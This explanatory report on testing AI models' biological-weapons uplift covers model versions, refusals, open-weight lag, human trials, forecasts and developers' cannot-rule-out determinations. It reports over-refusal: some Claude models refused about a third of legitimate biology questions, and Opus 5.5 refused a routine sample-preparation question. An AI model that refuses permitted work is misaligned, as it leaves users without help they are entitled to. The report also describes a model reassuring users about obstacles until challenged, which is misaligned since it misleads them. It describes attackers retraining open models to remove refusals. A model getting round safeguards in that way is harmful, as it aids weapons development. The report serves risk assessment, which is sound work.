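Anyone who repeats the laboratory trial with newer models must choose which version of each model to give the participants. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers that screen conversations. Testers can remove these safeguards or train the model further, so the same model may look harmless or alarming depending on which version they test.

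### Four versions of one model

| Version tested | What users meet | Risk question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public product with safeguards | Refusals by the model and, at some companies, blocking by classifiers | How much help can an ordinary customer get today? |
| Product with classifiers off | Refusals by the model only | How much help could a customer get if the screening failed? |
| Helpful-only model | No refusals | How much could the model help someone who got past every safeguard? |
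| Model further trained for biology | No refusals, and added skill | How much could a well-funded group get out of a model it controls? |

People can use a closed model only through a company's own service, so the public product is the best guide to its present risk. The released version of an open-weight model is a poor guide, because anyone can download the parameters and retrain the model. OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier safety tests of open models for examining only the released version.

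The main human studies used different versions:

| Study | Version used | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Public products | One model refused many detailed questions |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial, students | Ordinary GPT-4 | More than experts met |
| OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts | Helpful-only research version of GPT-4 | Refusal training absent |
| Anthropic's planning trials | Versions without safeguards | Safeguards absent |
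| Active Site's laboratory trial | Classifiers off | Only the models themselves could refuse |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several public products at once | 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty |

None of these trials used a model further trained for biology.

Some results carry over from one version of a model to another. People who gain little from a model that answers everything are unlikely to gain more from a version that refuses some of their questions, so the modest gains of the experts in OpenAI's study also suggest a limit on what ordinary GPT-4 could have done for them. If people gain a lot from a product that sometimes refuses, they would probably gain at least as much without the refusals. The null result of Mouton and colleagues doesn't show what their models could have done without refusals.

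### Two ways to misread a result

A model that refuses to answer can score as if it knew nothing about the subject. The released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long written questions about making a biological threat because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and trained it further on biology, it scored above the approximate expert level of 20%.

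Refusals also depend on the company. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of its legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none. A trial that gave novices only those Claude models would partly measure Anthropic's policy on biology questions. Switching off an added filter may not change much, because in two of Mahato's set-ups that seemed good at telling risky questions from harmless ones, the provider's own refusals accounted for all of that apparent ability.

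*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives a small example. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about a method of preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Its predecessor, Opus 5, answered, and a molecular biologist scored the answer 75%. The best answers from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%. One question and one judge are not enough to rank these models, but Opus 5.5's refusal was no evidence that it lacked the knowledge, and the user still got the answer from other models.

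The opposite mistake is to treat what an unrestricted model can do as the present risk to the public. Suppose a helpful-only model enables 20 more novices in every 100 to complete a task, but the public product blocks nine out of ten of them before they get the help they need, so it enables only two. The figure of 20 does not describe what customers can do today, but it still matters because safeguards can fail and an open model may later reach the same level. Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers is likewise about the model without safeguards, so it does not describe the present risk to the public.

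In mid-2025 the difference between the restricted and unrestricted versions may have been small for much biology work. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues used public models with safeguards on, and about nine in ten reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse. If one model refused, they could try another, so what they could get depended on the least strict model. However, these results are self-reported, and many of the questions concerned laboratory problems that also arise in legitimate research. Models might have refused more often if participants had openly asked for help with a weapon. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study and had stricter protections than earlier Claude models.

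Zhang and colleagues also scored a model's refusal as zero on the virus-design task, so the scores of models working alone may be too low there.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested whether an attacker could retrain the model to reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology, at which it would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also addresses whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

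Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests and another that they also trained on biology and web browsing. On OpenAI's own tests, the biology-trained version beat the helpful-only version of o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and scored lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss was too. On four SecureBio tests, the biology-trained version did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

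Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from browsing. A helpful-only model with web access may therefore be a reasonable substitute when testers lack the resources to train a special version. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of biology in part of gpt-oss's training data, but this did not obviously weaken the model. It still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had received the full amount.

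The study's answer to the second question is fairly secure. On most tests, another open model already scored about as high as the released version, even though the comparison favoured gpt-oss, the only open model that Wallace and colleagues retrained. Its answer to the first question is less secure. Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a determined group might get more out of the model. Nobody tested whether the biology-trained version helped people, and its rating depends partly on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High.

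### How far behind open models are

Open-weight lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. It shows roughly how long the public product remains the version to worry about, because once an open model catches up, people who want help without safeguards can get it from that model.

Epoch AI measures open models' lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, it put the average lag at three months. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or about eight index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI, using other organisations' data, gave a range of four to eight months in December 2025.

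Estimates of the lag for particular skills differ. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. There seems to be no published estimate for biology.

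### The laboratory trial on this timeline

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared on 18 February 2026. The table compares four models available to its participants with open models that later matched or exceeded their scores on the index.

| Closed model in the trial | Released | Score | Open model | Released | Score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.4 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 2 months |
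| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 146.7 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 9 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 8 months |

Most of these gaps are longer than Epoch's averages, partly because small differences in score can change the result by months. The interval around o3's score runs from 144 to 154. Qwen3 came within 1.5 points of o3 in July 2025, and counting that as a match would shorten the lag from nine months to three.

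On either reading, by the time Active Site published its results, anyone could download a model with about the same general ability as most of those in the trial. GPT-5 is the most likely exception, but participants had access to it for only about two weeks. If the trial had found a large uplift, the warning would have come three weeks after the release of Kimi K2.5, too late for anyone to withdraw the model.

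This timing also makes the null result somewhat more useful than critics of testing old models suggest. A trial of mid-2025 closed models with their classifiers off is a rough test of the open models people could download in early 2026, since anyone who runs a model on their own computer can do so without a classifier. The result is weaker evidence about open models that someone has trained further or altered to remove their refusals.

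### Whether a general index tracks biology

The timeline assumes that models with similar general scores are similarly good at biology, which may not be true. The released gpt-oss scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, well below o3's 147.3, but the version trained on biology roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after o3's release. For a group able to retrain a model, the lag in biology may therefore have been shorter than the lag on the general index.

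Reflection compared 13 open models in the results it published in November 2026 for its open-weight model Beam. The results show how much rankings can vary even within biology.

| Test | Beam's rank | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 8th | Kimi K3 |
| Advanced research problems | 8th | Kimi K3 |
| Virology troubleshooting (text-only VCT) | Joint 3rd | GLM-5.2 |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 1st | Beam |
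| Designing pieces of DNA with software | 11th | Three models tied |

No single number could predict all of these rankings. Some of the differences are small, but Beam scored almost 11 points below Kimi K3 on general molecular biology and slightly above it on the two tests closest to dangerous laboratory work.

The lag in biology could be longer than the general lag, as it seems to be in cyber. It could also be shorter if closed developers limit their models' biology training, as Anthropic did to some extent with Claude Opus 5. To find out, someone would have to run the same biology tests on open and closed models over several years, with refusals removed from both.

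### The Beam trial

In Reflection's trial of Beam against Kimi K3, twenty participants without a scientific or technical education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten could use only a pre-launch version of Beam and ten only Kimi K3, and they did not know which model they had. An expert marked each plan against 14 weighted requirements, and a fifth of the score depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages in order.

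The average score was 6.6 for the ten people with Kimi K3 and 0.4 for the ten with Beam. But only three people scored above zero, two with Kimi K3 and one with Beam. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been about 1.1. If the models were equally helpful, there would still be a 50% chance that at least two of the three were in the Kimi K3 group.

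No group worked without AI, so the trial cannot establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. The many zeros do suggest that most novices cannot write a good plan in five hours with either model, but they are much weaker evidence about the most successful users. Even if one novice in five could score as high as 56 with Beam, a group of ten would contain no such person about one time in nine.

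Refusals may also explain part of the difference. On a SecureBio test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused about 65%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. If the version of Beam in the trial was similarly strict, its users may have scored lower because it refused requests rather than because it was less capable. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it not to refuse, so a trial with a helpful-only version of Beam would have been more informative. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

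### A baseline that rises with each release

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially add to the threat compared with similar open models. This is a reasonable test for a single release. Kimi K3 had been available since July 2026, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so withholding a second model of similar ability would not have stopped anyone from using Kimi K3.

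Problems arise when one company after another applies the same test. Epoch AI's scores for five open models show how small increases add up.

| Open model | Released | Score | Gain over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | — |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
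| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Each gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so each developer could have argued that its model barely changed what was available. Together the gains total 9.4 points in eleven months, more than the average gap between open and closed models. These are general scores, but gains in biology could build up in the same way.

Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any single large step. Comparing each model only with the last open release sets no fixed limit, but OpenAI's question of whether a model reaches its High level does, as long as OpenAI does not move that level.

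A similar problem affects trials that compare AI users with people who have only the internet. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their internet-only group to avoid the AI summaries in Google's search results. As open models spread, fewer people will resemble that group. But if researchers replaced that group with one using the best open model, measured uplift could shrink towards zero even as novices became more capable. Including both groups would solve this, but it would take more participants, and Reflection's twenty participants were already too few to compare two models.

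## Forecasts, and the charge of moving the goalposts

Several people in this dispute have made predictions with dates attached, and some of those dates have passed. A prediction recorded before a result shows what its author expected, which is hard to reconstruct fairly once people know the result.

### A virology test that models passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. Respondents then estimated how that chance would change given each of thirteen things that AI models might be able to do by early 2026. If a model matched the best of five teams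 of virologists on the VCT, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

Most participants did not expect a model to reach that level until after 2030. According to TIME, they answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and in April SecureBio reported that o3 had reached it. The institute says models passed the mark in the months after the experts answered, although TIME's account could suggest that they already had. Most of the forecasts were therefore too late by at least five years.

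TIME also wrote that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year before. That treats a conditional guess as a finding. Someone who learns that models passed a hard test much sooner than expected may decide that the danger has grown, or that the test was a poorer sign of danger than it looked. Another survey answer gives some support to the second view. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. That is slightly lower than the estimate for a good test score, even though it would be a far more alarming event. The experts may have assumed that a model with such a score would have many other dangerous abilities, or they may not have compared the scenarios closely.

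### A laboratory result that forecasters overestimated

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, is a second study by the same institute. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
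|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists were furthest off in both columns, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected almost a third to succeed, and they expected AI to add relatively little. The ratio between their two forecasts is the lowest in the table and almost matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.32. People who have done laboratory work for years may have forgotten how hard it was at first. However, the groups were small, and the differences between their forecasts are not statistically significant.

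Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the result and answered again. This time the question about 2028 covered any human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This change is small, given that the success rate with AI was only a fifth of what they had predicted, but it is reasonable because the trial tested novices with 2025 models, while an outbreak could also come from a laboratory accident or a state weapons programme.

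Forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial's results was only weakly related to their views about risk. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, none of them virologists, the median risk estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. In the full group, the middle half of the original estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

Other surveys give much higher estimates. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 researchers estimated a 12% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and similar capabilities by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. That is roughly 3% a year, about ten times the median in either of the institute's studies. The difference is partly because the researchers were judging weapons of every kind and counted $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe.

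The institute's two studies found that models did well on a written test of laboratory problems sooner than experts expected, but that such models then helped people in a laboratory less than experts expected. Both mistakes could come from assuming that the test and laboratory work require the same skill. Anyone who assumes this will expect models to pass the test late, and will expect novices to gain a great deal once models pass it. The two studies surveyed different groups, so this is only a plausible reading. But it weakens the trend argument's premise that better advice leads to success in the laboratory, and it also gives sceptics little reason to rely on experts who say that a dangerous ability is years away.

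### Amodei's two to three years

Developers have made dated predictions too. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 about six months of tests that Anthropic had run with biosecurity specialists. He said that some steps in causing biological harm required knowledge people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that the models of the time could supply some of it, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that models would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers adopted suitable safeguards.

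The testimony bases its general case for rapid progress on three inputs to AI training. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplied together, these inputs were growing about six- to twentyfold a year. That estimate does not show how many missing steps a model will be able to supply, and Amodei described Anthropic's biological tests only in general terms.

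His forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. He was right about the direction of progress. Models had become much better at written biology by the end of the window, and in June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But the boldest part of his forecast remains unproven, because no public study from that period shows a model supplying everything an attacker lacks. Active Site's trial, which ended a month into the window, found nothing close to that for novices.

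The lack of an attack does not count against Amodei's forecast, because he was describing a risk, rather than a certainty, in a world without safeguards. With these qualifications, almost nothing that happens in public could count against the forecast. Trials of models without safeguards are a fairer test, since they measure the ability he was talking about.

A later warning is harder to check. In July 2025, TIME wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both warned that their tools were close to meaningfully helping people trying to make biological weapons. That same month, novices in Active Site's laboratory trial were using both companies' models with little visible benefit. But the warning, as TIME reports it, doesn't specify who would be helped or by how much, so the trial can't confirm or refute it.

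### "The next model"

Sceptics complain that whenever a study finds little effect, their opponents treat it as a reason to wait for another study. When SecureBio's virology test came out in April 2025, AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* warned that public AI systems risked "turning amateurs into capable threat actors". Active Site then gave amateurs some of the best of those systems, and they did no better than the group with only the internet. The sceptics' opponents replied that the models were already old, that the study tested chatbots rather than agents, and that people with training matter more than novices.

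Each reply may be correct, but together they would let someone dismiss any trial that researchers could realistically run. Trials take longer than the gap between releases, so there will always be a newer model. If a trial of agents also finds little, someone can point to newer agents, and if a trial of trained biologists finds little, someone can say that the real danger comes from states. If such findings can never weaken a belief in the danger, that belief is not based on results, and safeguards that depend on it could never be relaxed.

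Sceptics can add that anyone who calls the laboratory trial outdated should say the same of the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues found, because it came from models of the same months. This part of the complaint is weaker, because if models keep improving, an old finding of large uplift still sets a minimum, while an old finding of little uplift no longer sets a maximum. Stricter safeguards are an exception, since they can make a newer product less helpful than an older one. Those who call the trial outdated still need to answer the rest of the complaint, and they can do so only by saying what result would change their minds.

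### Whether experts matter more than novices

The move from novices to experts is also a claim about where the danger lies. Richard Moulange, the British researcher who expects people to use agents for biology, defended it in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin (2026). His team had compared novices, highly capable individuals, and groups at three levels of ability. He said they had looked for evidence that AI helps novices and had not really found any, but were finding it for people in the middle, such as doctoral students.

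Wiblin suggested that this is because advice makes the most difference to people who are close to succeeding. A complete beginner will probably fail whatever advice he gets, and a leading specialist does not need any. Depending on the task, the people close to succeeding may be anyone from state employees, for the hardest projects, to novices, for the simplest.

This explains who gains most per person, but the total also depends on how many people try. In the next table, AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by four.

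| Would-be attackers (all figures invented) | Number | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, if the task is hard for them | 1,000 | 1% | 3.9% | 29 |
| Novices, if it is almost impossible for them | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3 |
| Trained biologists | 5 | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Leading specialists | 1 | 95% | 98.7% | 0.04 |

Each trained biologist gains far more from AI than each novice, but novices would still account for most of the extra successes if 1% of them could manage the task without AI. If only one in 10,000 could, they would account for few. The claim that expert uplift matters more therefore depends on how close to zero novices' chances are in a real attack without AI. Active Site's trial can't be used to estimate those chances, because its tasks were much easier than an attack.

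The number of experts with bad intentions is just as uncertain. Transformer points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, while attacks remain extremely rare. But some of the few people who have attempted attacks had relevant training. Aum Shinrikyo had microbiologists, and the person suspected of the 2001 anthrax letters was one of the US government's leading anthrax specialists.

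Another reason to study experts is that measuring their uplift would provide an earlier warning if they can use a model's advice before novices can. But the evidence about experts comes from written work, such as Anthropic's protocol trials. Researchers have apparently not tested experts' uplift in a laboratory, as they have with novices. Hong and colleagues checked whether participants with more biology experience got more help from AI in growing cells, and found no clear sign that they did (p = 0.27). Since everyone in the trial was a novice, the result is weak evidence about people with years of practice.

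### The same charge against sceptics

Sceptics have also changed their argument. At first they could say that models got facts wrong, and the chatbots in the 2023 classroom exercise did leave out an important requirement for making one virus. As the answers improved, they objected that the facts were already online. Transformer describes early scepticism as based on the idea that chatbots could tell bad actors nothing that a search engine couldn't. After trials found that people with AI did much better on written problems than people with a search engine, sceptics put more weight on skill. In December 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues called the skills needed for complex protocols one of the main barriers to novices making biological weapons.

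Moulange also complains that he still meets biosecurity experts who say nobody will ever overcome the barrier of tacit knowledge, and who have never heard of SecureBio's troubleshooting test, on which models have beaten virologists. He accepts that a written test cannot measure how someone holds a pipette. But if hand skills are the only part of tacit knowledge that still counts, the barrier is smaller than the one these experts used to describe. Hand skills are also the most expensive part to test, so experts could keep claiming for years that they are a barrier simply because few people can afford to check. If robots later take over the manual work, sceptics could argue that equipment or intent is the barrier instead.

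Both charges treat the views of many people as if they belonged to one person. Some sceptics have stressed facts, others search engines and others skill, and someone who has stressed skill since 2023 has not moved the goalposts just because a colleague used to stress facts. The same is true of people who worry about AI. In his January 2026 essay, for example, Amodei warns about both average people with bad intentions and experts who could do more harm than before. The charge is fair only against a person or organisation that replaced one standard with another when the evidence went against its position.

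### Three questions about a change of criterion

Changing a criterion is sometimes the right response to new information. Three questions help to tell a good change from a convenient one:

1. Did the person state the new criterion before the result was known?
2. Is there a reason for it that would hold whatever the result had been?
3. Would the person have accepted the opposite result as evidence?

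Researchers already ask the first question about their own work. Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three core tasks as their main outcome before the trial, so they could not later present the better result for growing cells as the main one. The third question reveals when people call a study irrelevant but would have cited it if the result had supported their view.

| Change of criterion | Stated beforehand? | Independent reason? | Would the opposite result have counted? |
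|---|---|---|---|
| **By people who argue from trends** | | | |
| Tested model to next model | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Chatbots to agents | Yes, by some | Yes | Probably |
| Novices to experts | Yes, by some | Yes, but disputed | Probably, for most |
| **By sceptics** | | | |
| Wrong facts to facts already online | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facts online to laboratory skill | Yes | Yes | Yes, for those who asked for laboratory tests |
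| Troubleshooting to hand skills | Unclear | Yes | Probably |

The appeal to the next model holds up on the first two questions. Amodei was already extrapolating to future models in 2023, and Parry and colleagues asked about repeating the trial with newer models before anyone in their survey knew the result. Newer models also avoid some of the mistakes that misled the novices. But if 27% of the AI group had succeeded, as the forecasters expected, people worried about AI would surely have cited the trial as proof of danger. So the actual result should lower their estimate of the danger from mid-2025 models, and to some extent from the models that soon followed.

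There is a good reason to treat agents separately, because they do work that the trial's participants had to do for themselves. The interview with Moulange, which discusses agents and in which he emphasizes experts, was recorded on 16 January 2026, a month before the trial was published, so neither point was a response to the published results. However, the trial had finished five months before the interview, and some people in the field may have heard how it went. Anyone who warned about amateurs in 2025 and began to emphasize experts only after February 2026 has a weaker defense against the charge of moving the goalposts.

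Among the sceptics' changes, the comparison with a search engine is the easiest to defend. RAND built it into a study of models from the summer of 2023, and it is a fair test whether or not models turn out to help more than the internet does. In 2024 Peppin and colleagues cited the absence of a gain over the internet as evidence of low risk, so sceptics who rely on their review must now also accept as evidence the gains that later trials found on written work. In January 2024, before the trials with large gains, RAND and OpenAI had both pointed to the difficulty of carrying out a plan, so the emphasis on skill was not invented to explain those gains away.

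The sceptics' shift from troubleshooting to hand skills as the main obstacle is the hardest to defend. They have a sound reason for it, because novices who could consult o3 still chose the wrong DNA. But if models had failed the virology test, sceptics would probably have cited the failure as evidence that AI lacks tacit knowledge, so passing it should count as some evidence that AI has it.

### A result to agree on before the next trial

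Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, the same tasks and the same number of people. If 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimated probability of a large outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%, and if only 5% did, it would stay at 0.3%.

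The forecasters who gave these answers set a criterion before the result exists. They can't later dismiss a rate of 25% by saying that the laboratory was too well equipped, or treat another 5% as a sign of growing danger. Even a positive result would have a limited effect, since a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only slightly more than double the estimated risk. The forecasters also still disagree about the level of risk, and someone who starts at 0.005% could double that estimate and remain unworried.

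The forecasters do not expect such a jump. After learning the first result, they predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. In a group of 77, that would be about five and eight people, while 25% would be about 19. A repeat of the same size could therefore distinguish the alarming 25% scenario from the forecasts, but not the two forecasts from each other. It might also produce an intermediate result, such as nine successes against five, and it is unclear from the published estimates how to interpret that. People who want to hold each other to a criterion should decide beforehand what they would conclude from such a result.

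*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes another threshold. It estimates how the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and if a study of attack planning also found a significant effect. Most of Active Site's participants were students of this kind. Even on the trial's easier tasks, the upper end of the 95% interval for AI's benefit was 6.9 extra successes per 100. Mid-2025 chatbots therefore fell short of this threshold, though the trial could have shown that they met it.

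People may not keep to a criterion they have stated. In the institute's first study, the median expert said that the annual risk would be 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team. Models then reached that level, yet the 77 forecasters in the second study, surveyed months later, initially put the risk at 0.3%. They were a different group, and developers had strengthened their safeguards in the meantime, so the lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean that anyone abandoned an earlier forecast. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would show whether they raised their estimates as they had said they would.

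## "Cannot rule out" as a trigger for safeguards

Before they see results, AI developers also state the criteria that decide which safeguards a model gets. A cannot-rule-out determination is a developer's decision to apply safeguards because tests no longer show that a dangerous capability is absent. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all tightened their protections against biological misuse, although none claimed to have shown that a model was dangerous. According to Hindustan Times, they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

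### How the tests run out

A developer usually arrives at such a decision in four steps:

1. It defines a threshold, a level of ability that would call for stronger safeguards.
2. It gives each new model cheap tests, such as written questions about laboratory work. While models do badly, the developer can conclude that they are clearly below the threshold.
3. Models improve until they do well. The tests are easier than the real task, so a high score doesn't show that a model has reached the threshold, but it no longer shows that the model is below it.
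4. The developer must now prove danger, prove safety, or act without knowing. Either kind of proof takes slow and expensive trials with people, and the model is usually ready for release first.

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The distance below the threshold matters because a model just under it may have a successor above it, but this distance is hard to measure. The first version of the policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company admitted in October 2024 that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

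A developer that cannot rule out that its model would help someone make a biological weapon can apply safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model is dangerous. Waiting for stronger evidence can take months. The closest thing to a direct test is a laboratory trial, and Active Site published its results about six months after its trial ended.

### The determinations of 2025

Anthropic's threshold covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below the threshold, but expected that a later model might not be.

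Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company applied stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some tests, and some outside testers said that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. It also wanted to practise running them before they became necessary. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold, so it did not trigger the safeguards.

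The safeguards included classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI a few weeks later, doubted the tests but considered the decision largely justified. Their position is consistent, because evidence that does not establish a danger can still be too worrying to dismiss.

In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user, as "High" in biology and chemistry, meaning that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and chose the classification as a precaution. Google sets an early-warning alert below its threshold for dangerous capabilities. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert for biological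 weapons.

The companies acted on similar doubts but used different labels. Anthropic's label refers to a set of safeguards, OpenAI's to a level of capability, and Google's to a warning. OpenAI's is the easiest to misunderstand, because a reader who sees only the word "High" will naturally take it for a measurement.

### One threshold treated as reached, another not

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 in July. It judged, with some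 uncertainty, that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

The September determination shows how much these decisions depend on the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. It reports three automated tests relevant to CB-1.

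| Test | Result that would be notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

On the VCT, the model scored more than two and a half times the mark. Models passed that mark in early 2025, so it can no longer provide reassurance. The test can still distinguish between models, because even this one gets about two in five questions wrong, but small differences between scores mean little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. The only reassuring result comes from the DNA design test, but Anthropic plans to stop using that test because it doubts the scores show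 whether a design would work in reality.

Anthropic concludes that the model's capabilities "may cross" CB-1. It says certainty is difficult and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier, less capable models as having reached the threshold.

For CB-2, Anthropic relies mainly on expert judgement. Its two automated tests alone would not have supported the same conclusion, because Mythos 5.1 passed the threshold for notable capability on both. In one, the model analysed and designed RNA sequences and matched the best of 57 people recruited from the field. But specialists who tried to plan attacks with the model found that it rarely had new ideas, reassured users about obstacles until challenged, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The biologists rated its help at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert.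 Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

In another exercise, with a less comforting result, five biologists with doctorates were each paired with an expert in language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The plant-disease specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the markers could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With so few teams the result is only suggestive, but it concerns what CB-2 describes, a model making up for missing expertise.

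*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. It objects that the conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic reported no independent check of its judgement on these weapons. It also estimates that people doing the RNA task had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability.

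An exception to this pattern came in November 2026, when Reflection judged Beam against other open models instead of asking whether it was safely below a fixed level.

### How doubt becomes a finding

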